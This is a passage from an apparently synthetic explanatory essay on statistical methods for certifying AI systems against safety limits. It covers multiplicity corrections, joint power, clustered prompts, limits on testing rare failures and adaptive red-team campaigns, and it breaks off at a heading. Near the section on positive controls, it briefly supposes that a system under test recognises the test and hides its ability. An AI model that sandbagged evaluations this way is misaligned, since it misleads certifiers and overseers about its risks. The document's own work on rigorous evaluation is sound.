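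EMEA warns against choosing a statistical method based on a preliminary test, because the effect on the error rate is hard to work out. An AI tester who tried two automated graders and reported only the one that gave the better result would create the same problem. The tester could still run the second grader just to check whether the planned result holds up, since EMEA asks for no adjustment for checks of that kind.

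### Retests and new versions

One remedy for repeated tries is to fix their number in advance and divide alpha among them. With five tries, an alpha of 5 percent leaves 1 percent for each. In a test of 1,000 attempts, this lowers the number of failures allowed from four to two, because a system at the limit has a 1.007 percent chance of three or fewer failures, which is just over 1 percent. The stricter threshold also fails good systems more often. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent passes a metric 68 percent of the time on any given try, down from 95 percent.

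An authority that doesn't want to cap the number of applications can give each one half the alpha of the one before, starting with 2.5 percent, then 1.25, 0.625 and so on. The total never exceeds 5 percent. By the fifth application, a system can fail at most once in 1,000 attempts and still pass.

The authority also has to decide whether a developer can keep its passing results and retest only the other metrics. This makes no difference for a system that is at the limit on one metric and perfect on the rest. If the system is at the limit on two metrics and perfect on the others, keeping the passes raises its chance of getting a certificate within five tries from 1.2 to 5.1 percent.

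A repaired model is a different system, so its developer could fairly object if an earlier version's failure made the test stricter. If the authority promises only that each unsafe version has at most a 5 percent chance of being certified, it can test every version at the full alpha. But a developer with five versions, all just over the limit, would then have about a 23 percent chance of getting at least one certified. If the 5 percent is meant to cover the whole series, the authority has to divide alpha among versions as well as among repeat tests of each version.

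Choosing a version before the certification test does not require dividing the permitted error rate. The developer can compare 50 versions on one set of prompts, pick the best and have the authority test it once on fresh prompts. If that version is unsafe, it still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, kept development and testing apart in this way. Their software uses video of gallbladder surgery to check whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to start clipping. They developed it on 700 videos and fixed the code, models and thresholds before downloading the labels for 300 test videos. They then used those labels for a single planned evaluation.

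They also had to choose a threshold for how sure the software must be before it confirms, and they found a way to compare many thresholds without dividing alpha. Several error rates each had to be below 10 percent, including the rate of false confirmations on videos where one of three experts had disagreed with the majority. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step until any of these error rates fails its test, then keeps the last threshold that passed. Loosening the threshold can only raise the error rates, so the procedure can choose a threshold that is too loose only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold. It tests that threshold only once, however many thresholds remain.

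On the test videos, a standard threshold falsely confirmed 8 of 39 disputed cases, while the threshold chosen this way falsely confirmed 2. With only 39 cases, the upper confidence bound on the second rate was 15 percent, so the test did not show that the rate was below 10 percent. The chosen threshold also made the software much less useful, because it confirmed only 10 percent of adequate views in time, compared with 35 percent for the standard threshold. This shortcut does not work for model versions, because nobody knows in advance that each one is riskier than the last.

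### Making separate claims

An authority may want to state which requirements a system meets even if the system doesn't earn the whole certificate. It then needs to control the chance of making at least one false claim. If a system is at the limit on all four metrics and the authority tests each at 5 percent, that chance is about 19 percent.

The Bonferroni method divides alpha equally, so with four metrics and an alpha of 0.05, each claim needs a p-value below 0.0125. It works however the results are correlated, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The authority can also divide alpha unequally, for example giving 0.02 to the test for help with weapons and 0.01 to each of the other three, as long as it chooses the split before seeing the results.

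The Holm procedure first compares the smallest p-value with alpha divided by four. If that claim succeeds, it compares the next smallest with alpha divided by three, then alpha divided by two, then alpha itself, stopping at the first failure. It supports every claim that Bonferroni supports, and sometimes more, without further assumptions. If the system breaks k requirements, at least k claims are still open when the first false claim is accepted, so the threshold at that point is at most alpha divided by k. Each of the k false claims therefore has at most an alpha divided by k chance of being accepted first, and the total chance of accepting any false claim is at most alpha.

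The Hochberg procedure uses the same thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. If that p-value is below alpha, the procedure supports all four claims. Otherwise it compares the second largest with half of alpha, and so on. Once a p-value falls below its threshold, the procedure supports the corresponding claim and every claim with a smaller p-value.

The four p-values in this example are invented:

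| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm and Hochberg threshold | All-must-pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Result | One claim | Holm: one claim; Hochberg: four claims | Certified |

Holm's procedure stops at the second row because 0.020 is above 0.0167. Hochberg's procedure starts at the fourth row and stops there because 0.040 is below 0.05.

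The same data justify a certificate for all four metrics but only one separate claim under Bonferroni because the two methods allow different conclusions. The all-must-pass rule allows only the conclusion that the system meets every requirement, and allows no conclusion if any test fails. Bonferroni and Holm use lower thresholds because they let the authority claim any subset of the requirements. If the largest p-value were 0.060 instead of 0.040, the system would not be certified under the all-must-pass rule, but the other three methods would each still support one claim.

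Hochberg's first step is the same as the all-must-pass rule, so the method allows a full certificate if every test passes at full alpha, and may still allow narrower claims if some don't. But it is valid only under certain assumptions about how the test results are related, such as independence and some forms of positive correlation. When FDA's guidance was still a draft, BIO (2017), a trade association for biotechnology companies, argued that large trials should be able to use the method for three or more endpoints that aren't negatively correlated. FDA was more cautious in the final version, which says that the method usually keeps the error rate within alpha in simulations with positively correlated endpoints, but that this isn't guaranteed, and that the method fails for some negative correlations.

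Negative correlation could easily arise in tests of AI agents. If each task ends at the first failure, it can count against only one metric, so a high failure count on one metric tends to go with low counts on the others. Holm would be safer for such a test.

The prospective alpha allocation scheme divides alpha by multiplication instead of addition. The separate alphas have to satisfy

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₘ) = 1 − α

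The left side is the chance of making no false claim when the tests are independent. If the weapons metric gets 0.02, the other three can have 0.0103 each, compared with 0.01 under Bonferroni. The gain is tiny, and the chance of at least one false claim can exceed alpha if the results are negatively correlated.

For the invented assistant, the p-values are about 0.0005 for weapons, 0.0027 for planted instructions, 0.0005 for false reports and almost 1 for crisis advice. All of these methods support separate claims for the first three. An authority that had planned for separate claims could state that the assistant meets those three limits and still refuse the certificate. EMEA would be stricter about unplanned claims. If a drug trial misses its main objective but shows an unexpected reduction in deaths, EMEA asks for further study before accepting the benefit. For an unforeseen choice among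 several tests, it recommends a conservative correction such as Bonferroni.

### Testing in a planned order

Fixed-sequence testing gives every test the full alpha, but the tester must list the claims in advance, test them in that order, and stop at the first failure. The tester can make a false claim only if the system passes the test for the first requirement on the list that it doesn't meet, and the chance of that is at most alpha. This limit holds however the test results are correlated.

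The order of the tests can greatly affect which results count. In FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. Because the first endpoint fails, the second doesn't count, although Bonferroni would have accepted it. The authority could make three claims about the assistant if it tested crisis advice last, but none if it tested crisis advice first. A tester who reordered the list after seeing the results would bring back the choice that the method is meant to remove. The method also doesn't help a developer who wants to keep testing new versions until one passes, because it stops at the first failure.

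Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of claims. In the serial form, the tester moves to the second group only if every test in the first group succeeds, and then has the full alpha for the second group. An AI authority could make the four safety requirements the first group. If the system passed them all, the developer could then seek additional claims, such as a weapons failure rate below 0.5 percent. The tester would still need to correct for multiplicity within the second group. In the parallel form, the tester can test the second group after just one success in the first, so alpha must be divided among the tests in the first group. The parallel form would suit a drug with several alternative benefits better than a list of safety requirements.

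Graphical methods combine division with a planned order. Each claim starts with a share of alpha, and arrows show where that share goes if the claim succeeds. Suppose the weapons claim starts with 0.03 and the crisis claim with 0.02, and a successful claim's whole share goes to the other. If their p-values are 0.02 and 0.04, the weapons claim succeeds, and its share raises the crisis claim's threshold to the full 0.05. The crisis claim then succeeds too, though it would have failed at 0.02. The starting shares must add up to no more than alpha, and the tester must draw the diagram before seeing the data. FDA builds these methods from Bonferroni tests, so they work for any correlation among the tests.

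Holm and fixed-sequence testing are both special cases of the graphical method, as BIO pointed out when it asked FDA to give the method more prominence. EMEA had noted that many complex procedures have no confidence intervals that agree with their test results. An authority that wants to publish an upper bound for each failure rate may therefore prefer the simpler Bonferroni method.

### When the tests look for danger

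The methods so far limit false claims of safety. If the certifier instead presumes that the system is safe and tests for proof of danger, a false positive is a false alarm. With ten independent metrics, each tested at 5 percent, a system exactly at every limit has about a 40 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Any of the ten tests can lead to the conclusion that the system is dangerous, so under the principle of several routes, the certifier would need to divide alpha here too.

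But dividing the error rate makes unsafe systems harder to detect. With 1,000 attempts, a 1 percent limit on the failure rate and an alpha of 5 percent, the test flags a metric at 16 or more failures. A Bonferroni correction for ten metrics lowers alpha to 0.5 percent and raises the threshold to 20. If the system's true failure rate on one metric is 2 percent, twice the limit, the chance of detecting it drops from 85 to 53 percent.

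Drug regulators therefore treat signs of possible harm differently from claims of safety. EMEA calls correction for multiple tests counterproductive when researchers run many tests to flag possible harms, and considers a large difference in a serious side effect a cause for concern whatever its p-value. But if a company wants to claim that its drug is safer than another, EMEA treats the safety outcome like any other primary outcome. In its general guidance on trial statistics, FDA considers corrections appropriate when researchers use hypothesis tests for safety, but says that missing a real harm is usually the greater worry.

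In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for a lenient correction for multiple tests in studies of harmful capability uplift, meaning how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow. Such a study might compare people who have access to a model with people who have only a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, and that a strict correction such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They recommend that researchers report corrected and uncorrected p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, and recruit enough participants for at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

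The argument depends on a judgement about the consequences of errors, and it is persuasive when the harm is catastrophic. But false alarms still have consequences. BIO asked FDA to address corrections for important safety signals so that researchers could control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. A developer who has to delay a release or weaken a product after every alarm would have similar reasons to want a correction. FDA's general guidance also advises interpreting uncorrected significant results with care.

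A planned follow-up test can address much of this concern. Suppose the tester checks ten metrics, each at a 5 percent false-alarm rate without correction, and then repeats the test with 1,000 fresh attempts on any metric that raised an alarm. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit on every metric has only about a 2 percent chance of a confirmed false alarm. A metric with a true failure rate of 2 percent is caught 72 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent under Bonferroni. With 3,000 attempts in the follow-up, it is caught about 84 percent of the time. The tester needs to set the size and threshold of the follow-up beforehand. Otherwise, someone could keep repeating the test until the alarm disappeared.

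Finding no alarm doesn't establish safety, with or without correction for multiple testing, as Benda (2017) notes in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a presentation on European drug rules. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant uplift use an equivalence test to show that any uplift is below a limit set in advance. For a certificate, that means again presuming danger until the test shows otherwise.

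### Requiring safety and at least one improvement

A system must sometimes meet every requirement and also show at least one of several benefits. In *Multiple Endpoints*, a review of methods for drug trials, Tamhane and Logan (2003) describe a rule under which a treatment succeeds if it is not much worse than the control on any endpoint and is better on at least one. They set the permitted error rate (alpha) for each test by writing the desired conclusion with "and" and "or". Each part joined by "and" is tested at the full alpha, while alternatives joined by "or" must share it.

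The same approach works for more complicated rules. Suppose an authority would accept either a pass on one comprehensive test suite or passes on two smaller ones. The comprehensive suite has to share alpha with each smaller suite because it is an alternative to them, but the two smaller suites don't have to share with each other. With Bonferroni, each of the three suites therefore gets an alpha of 2.5 percent.

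Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, apply a mixed rule to A/B tests at Spotify, which give some users a changed product and others the existing one. The rule approves a change only if every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test and at least one success metric improves. In one example, a change meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening too much.

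With S success metrics and G guardrails, the settings are:

- alpha for each guardrail test: α
- alpha for each success test: α / S
- power for each test: 1 − β / (G + 1)

The success metrics must share α because any one of them can satisfy the rule, but each guardrail can be tested at the full α because all of them must pass. A good change can fail on any of the G guardrails or on the success metrics as a group, so these G + 1 possible failures must share β, the permitted chance of rejecting a change that is good enough to approve.

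An AI developer could use the rule to decide whether to replace a certified model, with four safety metrics as guardrails and two measures of usefulness as success metrics. If alpha is 5 percent and beta is 20 percent, each safety test uses an alpha of 5 percent and each usefulness test uses 2.5 percent. All six tests need 96 percent power. Non-inferiority tests alone would allow safety to decline slowly over many releases, so the safety tests should also use fixed limits. Adding these limits doesn't change how alpha is divided.

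Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a longer version of the rule with five success metrics and five guardrails. When the change was good and the metrics were independent, the adjusted design approved it 86 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a design that divided alpha among all ten metrics but planned each test for only 80 percent power. When no success metric had improved, the adjusted design approved the change in at most 4.5 percent of cases, while a design without corrections approved it in up to 11.3 percent.

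The longer version also blocks a change if any metric gets significantly worse or if a check finds a fault in the experiment itself. These are danger alarms, and Schultzberg and colleagues do divide alpha among them. With 14 such tests and a total alpha of 5 percent, each gets about 0.36 percent. That is reasonable for a music service, where a false alarm stops a useful change and a missed problem is seldom catastrophic. But a metric protected only by an alarm, such as the share of users whose app crashes, could get somewhat worse without blocking the release. Schultzberg and colleagues chose alarms for these metrics because an alarm doesn't require the experimenter to set a margin. That reason for relying on alarms alone doesn't apply to a safety certificate, which already has a limit for every metric.

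## How much testing does an all-must-pass rule need, and when is no feasible amount enough?

Requiring every metric to pass keeps the chance of false certification within alpha, but it gives a good system more chances to fail. FDA illustrates this with a trial that has two independent endpoints. If the trial has 80 percent power on each, its chance of succeeding on both is only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), so more than a third of such trials would fail even though the drug works. To raise that chance to at least 80 percent, FDA suggests about 90 percent power on each endpoint, which requires a larger trial.

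### Joint power

Joint power is the probability that a system passes every test when it meets every requirement by a stated margin. If K independent tests each have power P, joint power is P^K. If each test has 80 percent power, joint power is about 41 percent for four tests and 11 percent for ten.

If the results are correlated, joint power can be higher or lower than this, but only within limits. For tests with powers P₁ to Pₖ,

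1 − [(1 − P₁) + … + (1 − Pₖ)] ≤ joint power ≤ smallest P

The left side is the worst case, in which the system never fails two tests at once. The right side holds because passing every test can't be more likely than passing the hardest one. Two tests with 90 percent power each therefore have at least 80 percent joint power, however their results are correlated. Ten tests would need 98 percent power each for the same guarantee.

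Sørensen, Blanche and colleagues (2026), in *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics*, planned a new trial with data from SELECT, a heart trial of the drug semaglutide. The four endpoints had separate powers of 90, 90, 82 and 43 percent. Joint power, the probability of succeeding on all four, would be 28 percent if the results were independent and 43 percent if they were perfectly dependent. With the correlations estimated from SELECT, it was 42 percent, close to the maximum, because all four endpoints included cardiovascular deaths. More power on the three stronger endpoints would hardly have helped, since joint power could not exceed the weakest endpoint's 43 percent.

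AI testers can seldom count on such correlations. The correlation must be between sampling errors, so that a lucky result on one metric tends to come with a lucky result on another. If each metric has its own set of prompts, these errors are independent, even if a single flaw in training causes several kinds of failure.

### How the sample grows with the number of metrics

In the usual approximation, the sample a test needs is proportional to

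(z for alpha + z for power)²

where each z is a number of standard errors. A one-sided alpha of 2.5 percent has a z of 1.96, and 80 percent power has a z of 0.84. Two independent tests need 89.4 percent power each to reach 80 percent together, which raises the second z to 1.25. The sample grows by the ratio of 3.21² to 2.80², or about 31 percent. With five independent metrics of equal difficulty it grows by 72 percent, and with ten by 101 percent.

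Offen and colleagues calculated how much larger a trial with several endpoints must be than a trial with one, if both are to have 80 percent power:

| Correlation between endpoints | 2 endpoints | 3 endpoints | 4 endpoints | 9 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.74 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.48 |

In the trials they knew, correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8.

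For Alzheimer's disease, even the smallest of these increases can mean hundreds of patients. A trial of the proposed treatment tarenflurbil enrolled 1,684 people with mild disease and had to show an effect on both cognition and daily activities. With no dropouts and independent results, it would have had about an 80 percent chance of showing both effects for a drug that improved each outcome by 0.16 standard deviations. A trial with only one of the outcomes would have needed about 1,280 people for the same chance. According to Dickson and colleagues, the correlation between cognition and function in Alzheimer's is typically below 0.5, so allowing for it would not have much reduced the number of people needed to test both.

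Each additional endpoint increases the required sample size by less than the one before. In *Power and Sample Size Estimation in Clinical Trials with Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, Zhang simulated many trials with correlated results to find the smallest sample at which enough trials succeeded on every endpoint. For independent endpoints with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations each, 90 percent joint power required 1,052 patients for one endpoint, 1,295 for two, 1,433 for three, 1,538 for four and 1,609 for five.

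If one endpoint is much harder to pass than the others, requiring the others as well can add almost no patients. In Zhang's calculations for 80 percent power, a trial with two independent endpoints, each with an effect of 0.2, needed 1,035 patients. When one of the effects was 0.4, the trial needed about 785, the same as for the weaker endpoint alone. Offen and colleagues also consider the burden small when one effect is about half the size of the rest, or when the correlations between endpoints are above 0.9.

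These multipliers understate the number of attempts most AI tests need. Each patient in a drug trial provides a result on every endpoint, so a trial with ten endpoints needs about twice as many patients as a trial with one. An AI tester who writes separate prompts for each of ten metrics needs twice as many attempts per metric, or 20 times as many in total as a test of one metric.

Drug developers often can't find the extra patients that an all-must-pass rule needs. FDA advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, because adding endpoints reduces power, unless the additional ones are clinically very important. Dickson and colleagues simulated a rare-disease trial with only 32 participants, and their averaged test had more power than the co-primary rule whenever the drug worked equally well on both outcomes. AI testers can usually run more attempts instead of averaging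 or relaxing alpha.

### How many attempts the example needs

Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is 0.2 percent on every metric, a fifth of the 1 percent limit. The table gives its chance of being certified at several test sizes, assuming independent attempts and an alpha of 5 percent on each metric.

| Attempts per metric | Failures allowed | Passes one metric | Passes all of four | Passes all of ten |
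|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 33% | 6% |
| 913 | 4 | 96% | 86% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 95% | 81% | 58% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| 1,182 | 6 | 99% | 96% | 90% |

The smallest test that any system can pass requires 299 attempts per metric with no failures. It limits false certification as required, but it rejects this good assistant about ten times out of 11. The high rejection rate comes from the small size of the test, though a developer who saw it might blame the all-must-pass rule.

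A slightly larger test can also lower the assistant's chance of passing. From 913 to 1,048 attempts, the number of allowed failures stays at four, so the extra attempts only give the assistant more chances to fail. At 1,049 attempts the test can allow a fifth failure, and the chance of passing all ten metrics is 82 percent, up from 58 percent at 1,000 attempts. Before the test starts, a tester should therefore settle on a size at which the number of allowed failures has just gone up.

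The amount of testing needed depends more on the margin between an assistant's failure rate and the limit than on the number of metrics. An assistant that fails 0.5 percent of the time on each of the four metrics has less than a 4 percent chance of passing the 1,000-attempt test. For an 80 percent chance, it would need about 3,100 attempts per metric. With only one metric, it would still need just under 2,000 attempts, more than twice as many as the better assistant needs per metric to pass all four.

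When the margins differ, the tester can shift attempts to the metric with the smallest margin. Suppose an assistant fails 0.5 percent of the time on crisis advice and 0.1 percent on each of the other three metrics. With 1,000 attempts on each metric, it earns a certificate about 44 percent of the time. With 2,116 attempts on crisis advice, allowing 13 failures, and 628 on each of the others, allowing two, the chance rises to about 76 percent for the same total of 4,000. The developer's earlier tests can show which margin is smallest. The authority can accept any such split that it fixes in advance, because each metric is still tested separately at the full alpha.

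### When 1,000 prompts count for fewer

These figures assume independent attempts. If prompts come in groups of m that share a template, the variance of the measured failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the intra-cluster correlation. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from unrelated prompts, and 1 if all the prompts in a group always pass or fail together. The factor m − 1 appears because each result is correlated with those of the m − 1 other prompts in its group.

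The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. In Kaur's example, groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 294.

Clustered prompts make the test more likely to pass a system that should fail, and correcting for this makes it more likely to fail a good one. Suppose the 1,000 prompts for each metric consist of 100 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, and the failure rate varies between groups according to the beta-binomial, a standard model. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent then has four or fewer failures about 8.5 percent of the time, up from 2.9 percent with independent prompts, which exceeds the 5 percent alpha.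 To bring the rate back below 5 percent, the tester can allow at most three failures per metric. The good assistant's chance of passing all four metrics then falls to 43 percent, from 81 percent with independent prompts.

Kaur recommends reporting two upper bounds, one calculated from the actual counts as if the attempts were independent and one from a model that allows for clustering. Putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for independent attempts is not a proper substitute, because that formula requires whole numbers of real trials.

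Sending the same prompt several times is an extreme form of clustering. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported that four of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. The 95 percent interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response runs from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. The share of bad responses is closer to what users experience, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

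Repeated responses to the same prompt may add very little information about a model's overall failure rate. One model in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* failed in about 32 percent of attempts, with three attempts per prompt. If those attempts had been independent, about 32 percent of the prompts would have had no failures. Instead, about two-thirds had none, as would happen if a third of the prompts failed every time and the rest never did. Some of this agreement was expected because the test used a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied.

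Repetition is more useful for finding dangerous prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under different random seeds and temperatures. A single response matched a prompt's majority verdict 92.5 percent of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95 percent. *The Instability of Safety* therefore recommends at least three responses per prompt. But a majority verdict is too lenient for a certificate, because a prompt that produces eight dangerous answers in 20 would count as safe.

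Testing a new prompt usually improves a failure-rate estimate more than repeating an old one. If a tester sends 200 prompts five times each and the correlation between repeats of the same prompt is 0.9, the 1,000 attempts give an estimate about as precise as 217 independent attempts would.

### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

The strictest limits require by far the largest tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calculates how large n must be to bring that chance below 5 percent. The middle column gives these values of n, and the last column gives the approximate size of a test that allows four failures.

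| Limit | Attempts with no failures allowed | Attempts with four failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 913 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 91,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 915,000 |

Making a limit ten times stricter requires a test ten times larger, but the risk of failing a good system stays the same. A system whose true failure rate is a fifth of the limit on each of four metrics passes all four about 9 percent of the time if the test allows no failures, and about 85 percent of the time if it allows four failures per metric. With limits of 1 in 10,000, the four-failure test takes about 366,000 attempts across the four metrics.

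Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them could rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more, but none has close to 2,995. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would get a clean result 59 percent of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 1 percent of the time and the other 0.5 percent, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9 percent with the smallest suite, XSTest (250 prompts), to 59.3 percent with the largest, SafetyBench (2,100 questions). The chance is 18.7 percent with HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6 percent with AdvBench. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. For a common failure, with a rate of 8 percent, half the suites are large enough.

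These figures describe the suites' size, not their quality, and Kaur had to assume the failure rates. Two of the suites also measure something else, since the 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore better evidence of what 250 or 2,100 prompts can show than of the safety of any model tested on them.

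### The feasibility boundary

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system's failure rate is either p or half of p. A clean run of n attempts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 attempts and p at 1 percent, the multiplier is about 0.07, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 7 percent chance. With p at 0.1 percent, the multiplier is 0.77, and the same person would still give the higher rate a 44 percent chance.

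The feasibility boundary is the failure rate below which a clean result from even the largest test a tester can run wouldn't change the odds enough. If the tester can run 100,000 independent attempts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000.

How much the odds should change depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both hypotheses start equally likely, the odds have to fall to 1 in 100. That takes 915 clean attempts at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. By this standard, the lowest rate that 100,000 attempts can test is just below 1 in 10,000.

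The budget of 100,000 attempts is an assumption. A large developer might well run ten times as many, which would lower the boundary tenfold, but independent prompts are harder to add than attempts. A million variations on a few thousand ideas would have a large design effect, and clustering makes an unsafe system more likely to get a clean result. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular catastrophic failure lies below the boundary, since the true rates are largely unmeasured. A certifier therefore can't assume that a planned test is large enough just because it is larger than the public ones.

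### Stronger tests and positive controls

A tester can also get more evidence from each attempt. In an adaptive campaign, a skilled attacker keeps changing the approach in response to the system's answers. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign produces the harmful output if the system is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds of danger by

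(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90 percent and q₀ is 10 percent, one clean campaign cuts the odds to one-ninth of their starting value, and three cut them to less than 1/700 of it. Kaur calculates that an ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts to match one such campaign when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

A high success rate against dangerous systems is not enough to make a clean campaign strong evidence. If q₁ is 90 percent but q₀ is 85 percent, five clean campaigns together provide less evidence than one clean campaign of the better kind. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a clean campaign provides no evidence.

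When an attacker chooses each prompt based on the previous answers, the whole campaign is one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker, or at least a new random seed, and no information shared between the two. Counting 100 linked prompts as 100 independent attempts would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Measuring q₁ requires repeated trials on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If the campaign succeeds against the control in nine of ten trials, the lower 95 percent bound on q₁ is only about 61 percent. At that bound, with q₀ at 10 percent, a clean campaign against the real system would cut the odds that it has the capability to 44 percent of their previous level, compared with a ninth if q₁ were 90 percent.

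Failures may also be easier to find in the control than in the system under test. If the system recognises a test and hides its ability, q₁ would be lower than the control suggests. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because the tester needs a model whose risk is known to be acceptable. A campaign that finds no failures is mainly evidence about whether a skilled attacker can get the harmful output, not about how often ordinary requests produce it. A certificate with a numerical limit on the failure rate still needs a way to relate the two.

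### How drug regulators handle rare but critical events

Drug trials often have too few deaths to test a drug's effect on survival. FDA still considers it unreasonable not to record and analyse those deaths. It generally makes a more frequent outcome primary and the rarer one secondary. In some cancer trials, for example, the primary outcome is how long patients live without their disease getting worse, and overall survival is secondary. A sponsor can also include deaths in a composite outcome and plan a separate test of them, which counts only if the composite succeeds.

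This works for showing that a drug has some benefit, because slowing a cancer is valuable even if the drug's effect on survival remains uncertain. Certifiers can't as easily treat the most serious safety failure as secondary, because good results on more common failures don't make up for weak evidence about that one.

An AI tester could still use a more frequent event. Kaur points out that a stricter grader, which also flags borderline answers, raises the measured failure rate and can bring it above the feasibility boundary. If the stricter grader flags every serious failure, an upper bound on the rate of flagged answers is also an upper bound on the rate of serious failures. But a bound of 1 percent on flagged answers shows only that serious failures are below 1 percent, not below 1 in 10,000.

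To get further, the tester also has to bound the share of borderline cases that turn serious. Suppose one test shows that an agent begins to cooperate with a weapons request in less than 1 percent of attempts, and another shows that fewer than 1 percent of those cases end in usable help. Multiplying the two limits puts the rate of usable help below 1 in 10,000. For a combined confidence of at least 95 percent, each test needs 368 attempts with no failures, at 97.5 percent confidence, for a total of 736 attempts instead of the 29,956 needed to test the 1 in 10,000 limit directly.

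The second test is difficult because it has to start from situations in which the agent has already begun to cooperate. If these occur in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, collecting 368 of them naturally would take more than 36,800 attempts, and the whole saving would disappear. The tester could construct them instead, but the result would then hold only if the constructed cases were as likely to turn serious as the natural ones.

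### What a certifier can do

When a test is too small for the limit, the certifier can publish the bound that the test does support. No failures in 520 independent attempts supports a 95 percent upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate, and none in 2,100 supports 1 in 701. These bounds are more informative than a statement that testers saw no harmful outputs, and they require no extra testing. Yet when Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models, only one harm-rate result included the exact numbers of both failures and attempts. None included the information about clustering that a reader would need to interpret the rate.

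A published upper bound meets the requirement only if it is within the limit. Suppose the authority had set a limit of 0.1 percent on help with weapons. The invented assistant's upper bound of 0.47 percent would exceed it, and even 1,000 attempts with no failures would give a bound of 0.30 percent. Raising the limit to 0.5 percent afterwards would only fit the limit to the size of the test.

The authority can also ask for other evidence, such as repeated campaigns with positive controls, or experiments that measure whether the model helps people complete dangerous tasks. Kaur wants developers to state openly that clean test results can't certify categories below the feasibility boundary, and to name the evidence they rely on instead. That evidence isn't automatically stronger, though. Kaur calculates how far clean tests can shift the odds, but leaves the same calculation for human experiments,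 expert judgement and studies of a model's internal workings to future research.

If the other evidence is also too weak, the authority should withhold the claim. As long as the weapons limit is a requirement, an assistant that hasn't been shown to meet it can't receive the full certificate, even if a large enough test wasn't feasible.

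## Which metrics must be passed, and which may be traded off?

If no feasible test can confirm that a system meets a compulsory limit, no system can be certified, so an authority needs a good reason for each limit it sets. One view is that every serious harm needs its own limit, because the people exposed to that harm gain nothing from safety elsewhere. For example, an assistant's refusal to help with weapons does not protect someone in crisis who gets dangerous advice from it. The opposing view is that certification is a decision about total expected harm, so an authority may accept a narrow miss on one metric if the other results are good enough.

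Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks from work, set out both views in its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The report calls a rule equity-based if it starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection. Such a rule usually sets a maximum risk to any individual, whatever the benefits. A utility-based rule compares the benefits of reducing a risk with the cost. Critics say that equity-based rules push regulators towards worst-case assumptions, which overstate risks and lead to disproportionate costs. The weakness of utility-based rules is that they put no upper bound on risk.

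### Lindley's loss function

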